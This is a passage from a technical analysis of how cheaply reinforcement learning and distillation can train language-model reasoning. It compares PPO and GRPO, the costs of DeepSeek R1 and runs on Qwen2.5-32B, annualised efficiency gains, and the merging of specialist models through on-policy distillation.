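| Maths | 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Maths | 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal | 128 | 29.1 | – | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal | 512 | 32.9 | – | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal | 2,048 | 38.9 | – | 39.1 | 38.5 |

PPO's critic can save compute when batches are small, but it can add compute without improving results when they are large. PPO did better than GRPO with small batches, but GRPO caught up as the batches grew and overtook the version of PPO that relied most on its critic. In the terminal tasks, PPO with 128 rollouts per update did as well as GRPO with 512, and used an estimated 91 GPU-hours instead of 342. With 2,048 rollouts per update, the two methods did equally well, but GRPO used 18% to 29% less compute.

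The saving on small budgets is smaller if it includes pretraining the critic. For the terminal tasks, this took about 50 GPU-hours, which Wei and colleagues left out because all the PPO runs shared the same pretrained critic. Adding all 50 hours to the 91-hour run reduces the advantage from 3.8× to 2.4×. Each terminal result also comes from a single training run. The maths comparison may favour GRPO, because the researchers kept only problems that a related model had solved between one and four times out of five. That selection removes many of the groups that would have given GRPO no signal.

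Their explanation concerns the direction of each update. The expected similarity between an update from $B$ rollouts and the direction that would raise the average reward fastest is approximately

$$\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+\nu/B}}$$

where 1 is a perfect match. The noise, $\nu$, matters less as the batch grows, and $c$ is the similarity that remains with an unlimited batch. A critic tends to reduce the noise, but its errors also lower $c$. More rollouts can make up for GRPO's noise but can't correct the critic's errors.

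Longer tasks are noisier. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, GRPO's noise $\nu$ rose from 144 when an attempt consisted of 5 actions to 4,032 when it consisted of 200. If $c$ is 1, reaching a similarity of 0.71 takes a batch of $\nu$ rollouts, so the longer task needs 28 times as many rollouts per update. In Pendulum, a simpler task, the batch size at which GRPO overtook the PPO version that relied most on its critic rose from 4 for 5 actions to 256 for 25 actions and 65,536 for 200. *Learning Without Critics?* (2025) had also found that PPO did substantially better than GRPO on all but the simplest of its control tasks.

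The pattern helps to reconcile the other results, because SAO's maths and coding experiments used 128 rollouts per batch, well within the range where Wei and colleagues found that a critic helps. Frontier labs can use much larger batches, but they also train on much longer tasks, so it is hard to know which method needs less compute for them. The batch size at which GRPO catches up could also change, because the PPO in this comparison still rescaled its advantages in every batch, which Qi and colleagues found harmful.

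### Training a small part of the weights

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights $W$ unchanged and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to them:

$$W' = W + BA$$

At rank 1, the lowest setting, $B$ is a single column and $A$ a single row. For a weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, training then adjusts 8,192 numbers instead of 16.8 million. This saves memory and makes it easy to send each new version of the model to the machines that generate rollouts. *Async GRPO with LoRA across HF Jobs* (Dirhoussi, 2026) describes a Hugging Face system that sends only the adapter, which is a few megabytes at rank 1. The trainer and the generators can then run on separate rented machines without a fast connection between them.

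An adapter this small may be enough because rewards contain so little information, under a megabyte in total for R1-Zero. But LoRA saves little total compute. It cuts the arithmetic in an update by up to about a third, because training no longer requires a gradient for every original weight. It doesn't reduce the work of generating rollouts, which Wei and colleagues estimate took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time in their terminal runs. At that share, cutting the update by a third saves at most 7% of the total.

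### Do the savings multiply?

The best published savings are DAPO's twofold saving in steps over DeepSeek's run on the same base model, CISPO's twofold saving over DAPO, and the critic's 3.8-fold saving over GRPO. No recipe is likely to achieve their product, about 15×, because the three savings were measured under different conditions and all mainly reduce the amount of training needed to reach a given score.

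Several of the improvements overlap because they address the same problem. More precise arithmetic, GSPO's averaged ratio, CISPO's cap and SAO's discarding of stale tokens all limit the harm from unreliable probability ratios. Wei and colleagues used a rule like SAO's and trained their terminal agents successfully even with the output layer at the lower, 16-bit precision. A critic and a larger batch both reduce noise, so the critic's advantage disappears as batches grow. Khatri and colleagues found a similar overlap when they combined their changes.

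Savings should come closer to multiplying when they reduce different factors of a run's chip time. Choosing better problems reduces the number of rollouts, preventing long failures reduces the tokens in each one, and asynchronous generation reduces the chip time per token. If each cut its factor by a third, the run would use about 30% of the original chip time, a gain of 3.4×.

These savings can interfere with one another. DAPO's dynamic sampling adds little time in a synchronous system because it can use chips that would otherwise sit idle. In an asynchronous system those chips are already busy, so every discarded rollout takes up compute that could have gone to a useful one. Asynchronous training also uses staler data, so it may need more updates to reach the same score.

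## How much cheaper has it become to reach a fixed reasoning score?

Several of the best-documented open RL runs start from either Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B or a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. Comparing runs with the same starting model matters because a better one can raise the final score without any improvement in RL. On Qwen2.5-32B, the compute needed to score about 50% on AIME 2024 fell roughly fourfold in the first half of 2025. That is much faster than the historical pretraining rate, but the estimate is based on a handful of runs, and there is little evidence on whether the decline continued.

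### What R1 cost

DeepSeek is one of the few developers to have published itemised costs for a reasoning model. Its paper, *DeepSeek-R1*, assumes a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour.

| Item | H800 GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the SFT data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

An early outside estimate, which Epoch AI cited in 2025, put the cost of the RL at around $1 million, more than three times the actual figure. The actual figure excludes DeepSeek's preparatory experiments on a smaller model and the training of the base model, DeepSeek-V3. *LLMs4All* (2025) reports that V3 took 55 days to train on 2,048 GPUs, at an estimated cost of $5.6 million. Turning V3 into R1 therefore added about 5% to that cost.

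DeepSeek also ran RL on Qwen2.5-32B, and other developers set out to beat that run. DeepSeek's cost breakdown doesn't include it, so a comparison has to start from the number of training steps.

### Five recipes on one base model

DeepSeek's Qwen run scored 47% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 updates to the model, each using 512 rollouts. *DAPO* reports 50% with half as many updates. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reached 48% and claimed to use a tenth of DeepSeek's training steps. ByteDance's *VAPO* (2025) matched DAPO's score in 60% of the steps and eventually scored 60%. In June 2025 MiniMax reported that CISPO needed half as many steps as DAPO.

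Training steps are a poor measure of compute because they differ in size. Hu and colleagues used 8,192 rollouts per step, 16 times as many as DeepSeek. Their 1,200 steps therefore used 9.8 million rollouts, nearly twice DeepSeek's total. They also trained a critic, which adds computation to every rollout.

Training compute can be roughly estimated in arithmetic operations. Generating a token takes about 2 operations per parameter, and updating the model on it takes about 6, for a total of 8. DeepSeek also ran each rollout through a frozen reference copy of the model, which adds 2 and brings its total to 10. Using a critic as large as the model, without a reference copy, adds 8 to the original 8, for a total of 16. DAPO has no reference copy or critic, but if it discards half of its rollouts, it generates two for each one it trains on, so its total is also 10. The table applies these figures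 to a model with 32 billion parameters, assuming that rollouts average 5,000 tokens and that CISPO's saving carries over to DAPO's published run.

| Recipe | Date (2025) | AIME 2024 | Updates | Rollouts used in updates | Estimated operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's GRPO | January | 47% | 10,000 | 5.1 million | $8 \times 10^{21}$ |
| DAPO | March | 50% | 5,000 | 2.6 million | $4 \times 10^{21}$ |
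| Open-Reasoner-Zero | March | 48% | 1,200 | 9.8 million | $25 \times 10^{21}$ |
| VAPO, on reaching 50% | April | 50% | 3,000 | 1.5 million | $4 \times 10^{21}$ |
| VAPO, at the end | April | 60% | 5,000 | 2.6 million | $7 \times 10^{21}$ |
| CISPO | June | about 50% | 2,500 | 1.3 million | $2 \times 10^{21}$ |

The recipe with the fewest steps used the most compute, about three times as much as DeepSeek's. VAPO needed far fewer steps than DAPO to reach 50%, but the extra compute for its critic offset nearly all of the saving. Ranking the recipes by chip-hours would change the order again, because generation takes most of the time. A critic would then matter less, and DAPO's discarded rollouts could matter more.

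VAPO's final score is perhaps the best sign of progress in the table. VAPO scored 13 points higher than DeepSeek from the same starting point, with about 80% of DeepSeek's estimated compute, which is closer to frontier progress than to catch-up.

### Turning two runs into a yearly rate

If one run takes compute $C_1$ and a later run reaches the same score with $C_2$, the annualised efficiency gain is

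$$g = \left(\frac{C_1}{C_2}\right)^{1/t}$$

where $t$ is the time between them in years. DeepSeek published R1 on 20 January 2025 and ByteDance's paper on VAPO is dated 14 April, so $t$ is 0.23. Measured in steps, the saving is 3.3-fold, which works out at about 190× a year. Measured in operations, it is 2.1-fold, or 24× a year.

Even the second figure, 24× a year, depends heavily on the assumed answer length and the choice of endpoint. VAPO's answers grew longer than DAPO's during training, and if its rollouts were on average 50% longer than DeepSeek's, the rate would fall to about 4× a year. Using CISPO as the endpoint gives a fourfold reduction over 21 weeks, or 31× a year. Using Open-Reasoner-Zero would give about 60,000× a year when measured in steps, even though its compute went up.

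Each of these rates is based on two runs and one 30-problem test, on which a single problem is worth 3.3 points. The first run is also a doubtful baseline, because DeepSeek's 10,000 steps are the length of the whole run and the model may have come close to 47% well before the end. If so, the real saving is smaller.

DeepSeek also trained its Qwen model on maths, code and science, whereas DAPO used only maths problems. Some of DAPO's apparent efficiency may therefore come from its narrower target. *SRPO* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its system as the first to match DeepSeek's run on both maths and code.

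### Rediscovering what DeepSeek knew

In early 2025, open developers were also working out how to reproduce DeepSeek's result. Qwen2.5-32B scored only 30% when the DAPO team first trained it with ordinary GRPO. The team suspected that DeepSeek's paper had omitted important details, and noted that others had similar trouble. Getting from 30% to 47% was progress for everyone outside DeepSeek, but it didn't improve on the best existing method.

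Comparing with a badly tuned baseline can exaggerate progress. VAPO's finished recipe scored twelve times as high as its ordinary PPO baseline, which scored 5%. But Hu and colleagues reached 48% with ordinary PPO on the same base model. This is likely because they gave the final reward its full weight at every token, while VAPO's baseline gave it less than 1% weight at any token more than 100 tokens before the end of an answer. Reasoning answers run to thousands of tokens.

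### Bigger budgets for a small model

DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter model gives a longer record, from January to November 2025. *JustRL* (He, Qu and colleagues, 2025) compares four RL-trained versions of it. DeepScaleR lengthened the model's answers in three stages. ProRL trained for longer with a more elaborate schedule, and BroRL continued from ProRL's second version with 512 rollouts per problem. JustRL, the paper's own version, used one stage and fixed settings.

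| Model | Date (2025) | AIME 2024 | Average of nine maths tests | Total steps | Maximum tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | January | 29.9% | 37.7% | – | – |
| DeepScaleR | February | 40.2% | 44.9% | 1,750 | 22 billion |
| ProRL, version 2 | August | 51.9% | 53.1% | 3,450 | 280 billion |
| BroRL | October | 57.5% | – | 3,641 | 680 billion |
| JustRL | November | 52.6% | 54.9% | 4,380 | 140 billion |

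The last column is calculated as if every rollout ran to the length limit. For DeepScaleR, He et al. report 2.2 billion tokens, but their own inputs give at least 14 billion, so the table moves the decimal point one place, to 22 billion.

For most of the year, developers got higher scores by using more compute. BroRL's token budget was about 30 times DeepScaleR's. Only ProRL and JustRL reached similar scores, so comparing them gives a single estimate of the efficiency gain. Based on the published budgets, JustRL came three months after ProRL and used half as many tokens, which is equivalent to a 16× efficiency gain per year.

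This saving depends on He and colleagues' guess that ProRL discards half of the rollouts it generates. It discards groups of rollouts that give no training signal. If it discarded nothing, the two budgets would be equal and the annual rate would be 1×, or no progress. The actual answer lengths are also uncertain. JustRL's answers soon settled at 4,000 to 5,000 tokens, under a third of the limit, so it probably generated about 40 billion tokens rather than 140 billion.

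Measuring compute in GPU-hours avoids the problem of answer length, but figures have been published for only a few of the recipes. JustRL used 32 A800 chips for about 15 days, or about 11,500 GPU-hours. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (Akgül, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) puts DeepScaleR at 3,800 GPU-hours on the similar A100 chip, at a cost of about $4,500. JustRL used about three times as many GPU-hours and scored 12 points higher on AIME. Without the intermediate scores and costs of each run, we can't tell how much of the gain came from a better method.

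JustRL's main contribution may be showing how many refinements a developer can leave out. It kept only one of the techniques that had accumulated during the year, DAPO's higher clipping limit. A penalty for overlong answers had added 3 points in DAPO's tests, but adding it to JustRL lowered the AIME score from about 55% to 50%, and adding a more lenient answer checker as well lowered it to 45%. A technique that saves compute in one recipe can evidently waste it in another, so a list of published improvements is a poor guide to cumulative progress.

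In 2026, Akgül and colleagues replaced the RL loop with a method called ReasonMaxxer. It samples a few hundred solutions from the base model, finds the tokens where the model was uncertain, and trains it to prefer the choices that led to correct answers. They report that it matches full RL on six maths tests at about a thousandth of the cost. If this holds for DeepScaleR, one of the RL-trained models they used for comparison, reaching its score took 3,800 GPU-hours in February 2025 and about four in May 2026, a reduction of around 250× per year.

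The same saving is harder to achieve for stronger models. JustRL averages 10 points more than DeepScaleR on He and colleagues' tests, and a method that learns from a few hundred of the base model's own solutions may not reach that score. But the result suggests that the early RL runs were very wasteful given their modest improvements.

### Starting from a better base

Changing the base model can make most of this RL unnecessary. He et al. applied the same recipe to OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B, a model of the same size that had also been trained on larger models' solutions.

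| Base model | AIME before RL | AIME after RL | Nine-test average before RL | Nine-test average after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's 1.5B model | 29.9% | 52.6% | 37.7% | 54.9% |
| OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B | 58.8% | 69.7% | 56.7% | 64.3% |

The Nemotron model before RL scored higher on both measures than the DeepSeek model did after 11,500 GPU-hours of RL. Reaching 52.6% on AIME therefore requires no RL when starting from the Nemotron model.

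The average score rises by 26.7 points from the weaker base model without RL to the stronger one with RL. The share attributed to the base model depends on which change comes first. Switching base models before applying RL adds 19.1 points, or 72% of the total, but if RL is applied first, switching adds only 9.4 points, or 35%. The shares differ this much because the base model's training and RL partly teach the same skills.

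The stronger base does worse on Minerva, a set of university-level science and maths problems. It scored 26.9% before RL and 30.2% afterwards, while DeepSeek's model rose from 34.7% to 51.5%. Using a different test could therefore reverse the conclusion about which base saves more RL.

The better base model did not reduce the compute needed for each RL step either. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) estimates, from measurements on a single A6000 chip, that one JustRL step took at least 2.3 GPU-hours for DeepSeek's model and 4.0 for Nemotron's. The Nemotron model took about 50% longer to generate the same number of answers, probably because its answers were longer. Multiplying these estimates by the number of steps in each run gives a total about a third higher for the Nemotron run, even though He and colleagues' maximum-token budget for it is a fifth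 lower.

Larger models' scores also depend on the base model. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, which is built on V3, with nearly the same recipe as its run on Qwen2.5-32B. Both runs took a little over 10,000 steps of 512 rollouts, but R1-Zero scored 77.9% and the Qwen model scored 47%. V3 is much larger but uses only 37 billion parameters for each token, so it needed only slightly more operations per token. R1-Zero also had a higher length limit late in training, which explains some of the 31-point difference but probably not most of it.

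Newer base models seem to let RL reach a given score with a smaller model. DAPO brought Qwen2.5-14B to 18.2% on AIME 2024 in *Re²* (2026), and the newer Qwen3-4B to 19.0% in *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026). With the same number and length of rollouts, the smaller model would need about 3.5 times less RL compute. The two papers used different training and testing conditions, so the comparison is only suggestive.

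Part of the cost has moved into earlier training, where it is easy to overlook. DeepScaleR's $4,500 training run started from a model distilled from R1, and R1 had cost $294,000 on top of V3's $5.6 million. Many developers can download the finished model without paying those costs again, but a lab at the frontier has no such model to download.

Newer base models may also benefit from uncounted RL compute that was spent on other models. Once o1 and similar models were available, their worked solutions could spread across the web and into other developers' pretraining data. DeepSeek tested whether RL worked without such data by training Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released a month before o1. After about 10,000 updates, the model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. RL can therefore produce large gains without solutions from earlier reasoning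 models, but the experiment doesn't show how much those solutions contribute to the performance of later base models.

### A fast start, then too little evidence

On Qwen2.5-32B, the whole measured saving came between January and June 2025, when the compute needed to reach a fixed score fell by an estimated factor of four. At the historical pretraining rate of 2.7× a year, it would have fallen by a factor of about 1.5 over those 21 weeks. Even if unequal rollout lengths or DeepSeek's overlong run exaggerate the estimate by a factor of two, RL still improved faster than pretraining usually does.

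This pace may not have continued. The first recipes had obvious faults, such as clipping that limited how much training could raise the probability of rare tokens, and fixing them gave large one-time gains. The 1.5-billion-parameter models provide only weak evidence for the second half of 2025, because their gain between August and November could be anywhere from zero to twofold.

If nobody had reached 50% on Qwen2.5-32B more cheaply by early December 2026, the fourfold saving would average 2.1× a year since R1, slower than pretraining. That rate is closer to a lower bound than an estimate, because researchers have largely moved on to newer base models and have little reason to keep lowering the cost of an old score. A further saving of about 1.6× at any time since June 2025 would have been enough to match the pretraining rate. ReasonMaxxer's reported saving is hundreds of times larger than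 that, so testing it on Qwen2.5-32B at the 50% level would be especially informative.

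## Does distilling reasoning into small models push the frontier forward?

Distillation is usually the way to give a small model an ability that a larger one already has with the least compute. In one of Alibaba's tests, distillation outperformed RL on the same small model while using a tenth of the GPU-hours. But someone has to train the larger model first, so most of this saving is catch-up progress. In 2026, several developers used distillation to combine separately trained specialists into one general model. This probably increases what developers can achieve with a given budget, though it is hard to say by how much.

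### Learning from the teacher's solutions

In the simpler form, off-policy distillation, the teacher writes solutions to a large set of problems and the developer filters them. The student then trains on the remaining solutions just as in SFT, learning to predict each token of the teacher's text. For a solution $y$ to a problem $x$, it minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the solution up to that token. The developer needs only the teacher's text, so a model behind a public interface can serve as the teacher.

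DeepSeek made six students this way, with 1.5 billion to 70 billion parameters. It fine-tuned existing Qwen and Llama models for two or three passes over 800,000 samples generated with R1, and used no RL on the students.

The weakness of this method is that the student trains only on text the teacher would write. When it generates its own answers, it will eventually make a mistake the teacher never makes, and it has seen no examples of how to continue from there. One error then leads to others, which matters most in long answers.

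### Scoring the student's own attempts

In on-policy distillation, the student writes the solutions. The teacher then processes each one in a single pass, which gives the probability that the teacher would have assigned to every token the student chose. Training lowers the average gap between the two models, a quantity known as the reverse KL divergence:

$$\text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_T) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\big]$$

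Here $\pi_T$ is the teacher, and the average runs over text that the student wrote. (Averaging over the teacher's text would give the forward version, which off-policy distillation minimises.) Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation*, an October 2025 study by an American AI company, implements this with ordinary RL software by giving each token the advantage

$$A_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

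In the earlier rollout that counted 1 as a prime and got 78, GRPO gave every token the same advantage, −0.58. If the student had given "1" a probability of 0.5 at the start of its list and the teacher had given it 0.01, that token's advantage under distillation would be $\log(0.01/0.5)$, or −3.9. The final "78" is the correct sum of the wrong list, so both models would give it a probability near 1. Its advantage would be about zero, so training would mainly correct the inclusion of 1.

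Thinking Machines Lab saw this pattern on a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan. The words that began a wrong line of reasoning received the largest penalties, and the wrong final answer received none.

A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit of information per attempt, while the information in a teacher's feedback grows with the number of tokens. The teacher's feedback is also less noisy, so smaller batches are enough. It doesn't depend on the final answer, so the student can learn from unfinished attempts and from problems it always fails, which give GRPO no signal.

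To compare distillation with RL, Thinking Machines Lab trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with RL on maths problems, then used the result as a teacher for the original base model. RL took 70 steps, while distillation reached the same AIME score in fewer than 10. Because distillation also worked with shorter attempts and smaller batches, it used 50 to 100 times less compute in total.

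That figure excludes the RL run that produced the teacher, so anyone who wanted only this one model would have gained nothing from distillation. Thinking Machines Lab suggests that most RL compute goes to searching for a good strategy, and that teaching the strategy afterwards takes little. If so, distillation reduces the compute needed for teaching but not for the search.

The student also has to be fairly close to the teacher already. Reverse KL adjusts the probabilities of tokens that the student samples, so the student can't easily learn something it never writes. Developers therefore tend to start with off-policy distillation, as Alibaba did for its smaller Qwen3 models.

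### Distillation against RL on the same model

DeepSeek compared the two approaches on Qwen2.5-32B. It trained one copy with RL for more than 10,000 steps, as described in the previous section, and the other on R1's 800,000 samples.

| Test | After RL | After distillation from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 47.0% | 72.6% |
| MATH-500 | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench | 40.2% | 57.2% |

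The distilled model scored higher than the RL-trained model on every test. Some of the gap reflects an early and inefficient RL recipe, but even VAPO, the best of the later recipes on this base model, reached only 60% on AIME. The scores aren't adjusted for answer length, so part of the gap could come from the distilled model having learned to write longer answers.

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) also gives the compute used. Alibaba took an 8-billion-parameter model already trained with off-policy distillation and improved it in two ways.

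| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-policy distillation only | 55.0% | 55.6% | Not reported |
| Followed by RL | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
| Followed by on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

Both runs started from a model that had learned from a teacher, so the RL result also reflects some distillation. Alibaba used RL for its two flagship models and distilled them into six smaller ones. It says distillation took a tenth of the GPU-hours of putting each small model through the full four-stage process.

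### How many examples does a student need?

A student model can improve a lot at first with very little data. For *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that two Qwen models could already solve, then picked 1,000 across 50 subjects, favouring those with long solutions. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these solutions took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips (about 7 GPU-hours) and raised its AIME 2024 score from 26.7% to 50.0%.

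That matches DAPO's score, but the starting model had already been through post-training. Picking 1,000 examples at random, or by length or variety alone, lowered the AIME score by about 30 percentage points on average, which is nine problems out of 30. Using all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over the chosen 1,000.

Only 53.6% of the chosen solutions were correct, so the student was probably learning to work through a problem at length using mathematics it already knew, more than learning new mathematics. *LIMO* (2025) used a similarly small, carefully selected set. *LIMOPro* (2025) then refined LIMO's solutions, and a 32-billion-parameter student trained on the refined set was 11.8% more accurate on AIME and gave answers that were 15.3% shorter.

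Going further takes much more data or a better teacher. DeepSeek's student of the same size, trained on 800 times as many examples as s1, scored 72.6%. Two other 32-billion-parameter students each learned from 17,000 examples. The one taught by R1 scored 63.3%, and the one taught by QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier and weaker reasoning model, scored 43.3%. Their developers also chose different problems, so the difference in teachers may not explain the whole gap.

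Adding data helped more steadily when Thinking Machines Lab trained its 8-billion-parameter model on OpenThoughts-3, a public collection of solutions written by QwQ-32B. After the first 50,000 to 100,000 prompts, the model's AIME score rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of prompts. The score reached 60% at 400,000 prompts and would reach 70% at about 2 million if the trend continued.

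This is compatible with s1's finding that 59,000 examples were no better than 1,000. Muennighoff and colleagues started from a larger model that had already been through post-training, and they had rejected most of the extra examples as too easy or badly formatted. A thousand good examples can bring out abilities that such a model nearly has, but gaining another 10 or 20 points seems to take hundreds of thousands.

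### Counting the teacher's compute

Published estimates of the compute saved by distillation depend heavily on whether they include the compute used to train the teacher. According to Epoch AI, DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, BERT, with 3% of the training compute. That is a saving of more than 30-fold if BERT already exists, but if BERT has to be trained first, the total is 103% of BERT's compute and the distilled model is slightly worse than BERT.

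Thinking Machines Lab compared on-policy distillation with continued off-policy distillation as ways to raise its student from 60% to 70% on AIME. On-policy distillation took about 150 steps. The lab did not run the off-policy alternative, but extrapolated from the trend that it would have to continue to 2 million prompts. It reports that on-policy distillation reduces compute 9-fold, or 30-fold if the teacher's compute for writing the off-policy solutions is included. Both figures appear to cover only the gain from 60% to 70%. The last two rows of this table add the compute for the first 400,000 prompts, which both methods need.

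| What the comparison covers | Off-policy (operations) | On-policy (operations) | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| From 60% to 70%, solutions free | $1.5 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ | 9× |
| From 60% to 70%, solutions paid for | $4.9 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.7 \times 10^{20}$ | 30× |
| From the base model to 70%, solutions free | $1.9 \times 10^{21}$ | $5.5 \times 10^{20}$ | 3.4× |
| From the base model to 70%, solutions paid for | $6.1 \times 10^{21}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{21}$ | 4.4× |

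A developer starting from the base model therefore saves a factor of three or four, which is still a good result for one change in method.

None of these rows includes training the teacher. If $S$ is the compute for one student, $T$ the compute for the teacher and $n$ the number of students that share it, each student really costs

$$S + \frac{T}{n}$$

Suppose training each student takes 1,800 GPU-hours, as in Alibaba's test, and training the teacher takes as many as R1 did. DeepSeek used 147,000 GPU-hours to turn V3 into R1, and about 2.7 million to train V3 (2,048 chips for 55 days). Alibaba didn't use R1 as its teacher, so the combination is hypothetical, but the scale is realistic.

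| Students sharing the teacher | GPU-hours per student, with the teacher's post-training | GPU-hours per student, with its pretraining as well |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 149,000 | 2.9 million |
| 6 | 26,000 | 477,000 |
| 100 | 3,300 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 1,900 | 4,700 |

Direct RL took 17,920 GPU-hours. Distillation takes fewer GPU-hours per student once 10 students share the teacher's post-training, or 177 if its pretraining is also counted. For a single student, distillation takes eight times as many GPU-hours as direct RL, even counting only the teacher's post-training.

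Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, reached a similar conclusion for pretraining, using students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation saved compute if the teacher already existed or had other uses, but ordinary pretraining was better if a developer had to train a teacher for just one student. The advantage of distillation disappeared once the student had enough data and compute. Making the teacher stronger also eventually made the student worse, because the student could no longer imitate it well.

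Whether to count the resources used to train the teacher depends on the question. A company that built its teacher to sell, or a developer who downloads one, can reasonably leave them out, as catch-up estimates usually do. Estimates of frontier progress have to include them. DeepSeek made a similar distinction when it called distillation economical and effective but said that going further may still need stronger base models and larger-scale RL.

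### Merging specialists into one model

Some of the strongest open models of 2026 learned from several teachers, each better than the others in its own field. The argument that distillation only helps followers depends on the student ending up as a weaker copy of a single teacher, which doesn't describe these models.

RL on one kind of task tends to produce a specialist. *Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (October 2026) describes the usual result as a family of models from one base, each far ahead in its own domain and far behind in the others. Developers could instead train one model on every domain at once, but progress in one domain can undo progress in another. Averaging the specialists' weights has the same problem, which the *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) calls a see-saw effect.

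For *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), DeepSeek dropped the stage in which it had previously run RL on a mixture of tasks. It trained more than ten specialists separately, each with SFT and then GRPO, and distilled them into one student by minimising

$$\sum_{i} w_i \, \text{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i})$$

where $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $w_i$ its weight. The student writes an attempt at, say, a maths problem, and mainly the maths specialist's probabilities guide the update. DeepSeek says this largely avoids the losses that come with mixed RL and with merging weights.

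Other developers adopted the same approach within months, in slightly different forms:

| Model | Date (2026) | Specialists | How the developer used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | June | More than 10 | Compares probabilities over the whole vocabulary |
| KAT-Coder-V2.5 | July | 5 | Four experts in coding and agent work, one in general knowledge |
| Motif 3 | August | 7 | Compares only the token that the student chose, and uses no rewards |
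| Beam | November | 2 | One for reasoning and agent tasks, one for helpfulness and safety |

DeepSeek compares the whole vocabulary because it found the single-token version, which takes less compute, noisy and often unstable. But *Motif 3* (2026) describes a full merging stage that used the single-token version, so comparing the whole vocabulary may not always be necessary.

Merging the specialists into one student may add little compute. They share a starting point with the student, as the two models did in Thinking Machines Lab's 50- to 100-fold result. If that ratio held here and each of ten specialists took 100 units of RL compute, teaching the student all their skills would add 10 to 20 units to the 1,000 already used. But the ratio comes from one small model and short maths problems, and the saving could be much smaller for agent tasks with very long attempts.

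This counts as frontier progress if the merged model is better than one trained on the same total compute with mixed RL. The developers' reports give reasons to expect that, and DeepSeek's decision to replace a working stage in its flagship recipe is decent evidence that it saw a benefit. But part of the appeal is practical. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) points out that a developer can train and evaluate each expert independently before combining them. Teams can also work in parallel and repeat one failed run without rerunning the others. This saves calendar time and perhaps avoids wasting compute, but it doesn't make a successful run more efficient.

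Merging also mostly broadens the range of areas in which the model does well. In maths, the merged model is likely to reach roughly the level of the maths specialist, which got there through RL. Merging can even make the model worse in areas that no specialist covers. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that Nvidia counters this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as an extra teacher for those areas.

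### Overtaking the teacher

A student can also surpass its teacher if it is then trained with RL. Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model did this in 2025. Its first reasoning examples came from QwQ-32B, a smaller and older model that scores 79.5% on AIME 2024. After training on these examples, the Qwen3 model scored 70.1%, and 170 steps of RL on fewer than 4,000 problems then raised its score to 85.1%.

QwQ-32B gave the larger model a starting point that took little compute to reach, and RL then improved it further. The larger model also had a better base model than QwQ-32B, which probably explains much of its higher final score. Still, this example shows how a frontier lab can use distillation without copying a rival. The lab can train its next model on its previous model's reasoning, then use RL compute for further improvement instead of rediscovering long solutions from scratch.

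Two 2026 papers modify on-policy distillation to try to make a student outperform its teacher. *Eliciting Weak-to-Strong Generalization with On-Policy Reverse Distillation* (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter student on logic puzzles, using an 8-billion-parameter teacher that had been through 105 steps of RL. The student eventually beat the teacher's 64.5%, while ordinary on-policy distillation collapsed midway and never caught up. On AIME 2024, the same method took a 1.7-billion-parameter student from 10% to over 41% in 150 updates. GRPO reached about 25% after 150 updates and 35% after 240.

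These students are far too small to provide much direct evidence about the frontier, and logic puzzles are a narrow test. But the AIME result suggests that a teacher can speed up a student's learning without determining its final performance.

*Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026) is closer to what a frontier lab would need, because it transfers learning from small models to a larger one. It builds a stand-in teacher from a frozen 8-billion-parameter model and two versions of a 4-billion-parameter model, from before and after RL. The difference between the two small versions indicates what RL taught, and the method applies that difference at the larger size. Each training step took only about 20% longer than in ordinary on-policy distillation (1,043 seconds compared with 868), because generating the student's attempts takes most of the time in both. If this worked at scale, a lab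 could do its compute-intensive RL search on a small model and transfer the result to a larger one. The main test is whether the large model ends up better than it would after direct RL with the same total compute.

A model can't simply serve as its own teacher yet. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) gave reasoning models the solution to each problem and had them teach copies of themselves that lacked it. Across five Qwen3 and OLMo models, this lowered accuracy on competition maths by up to 17% in relative terms.

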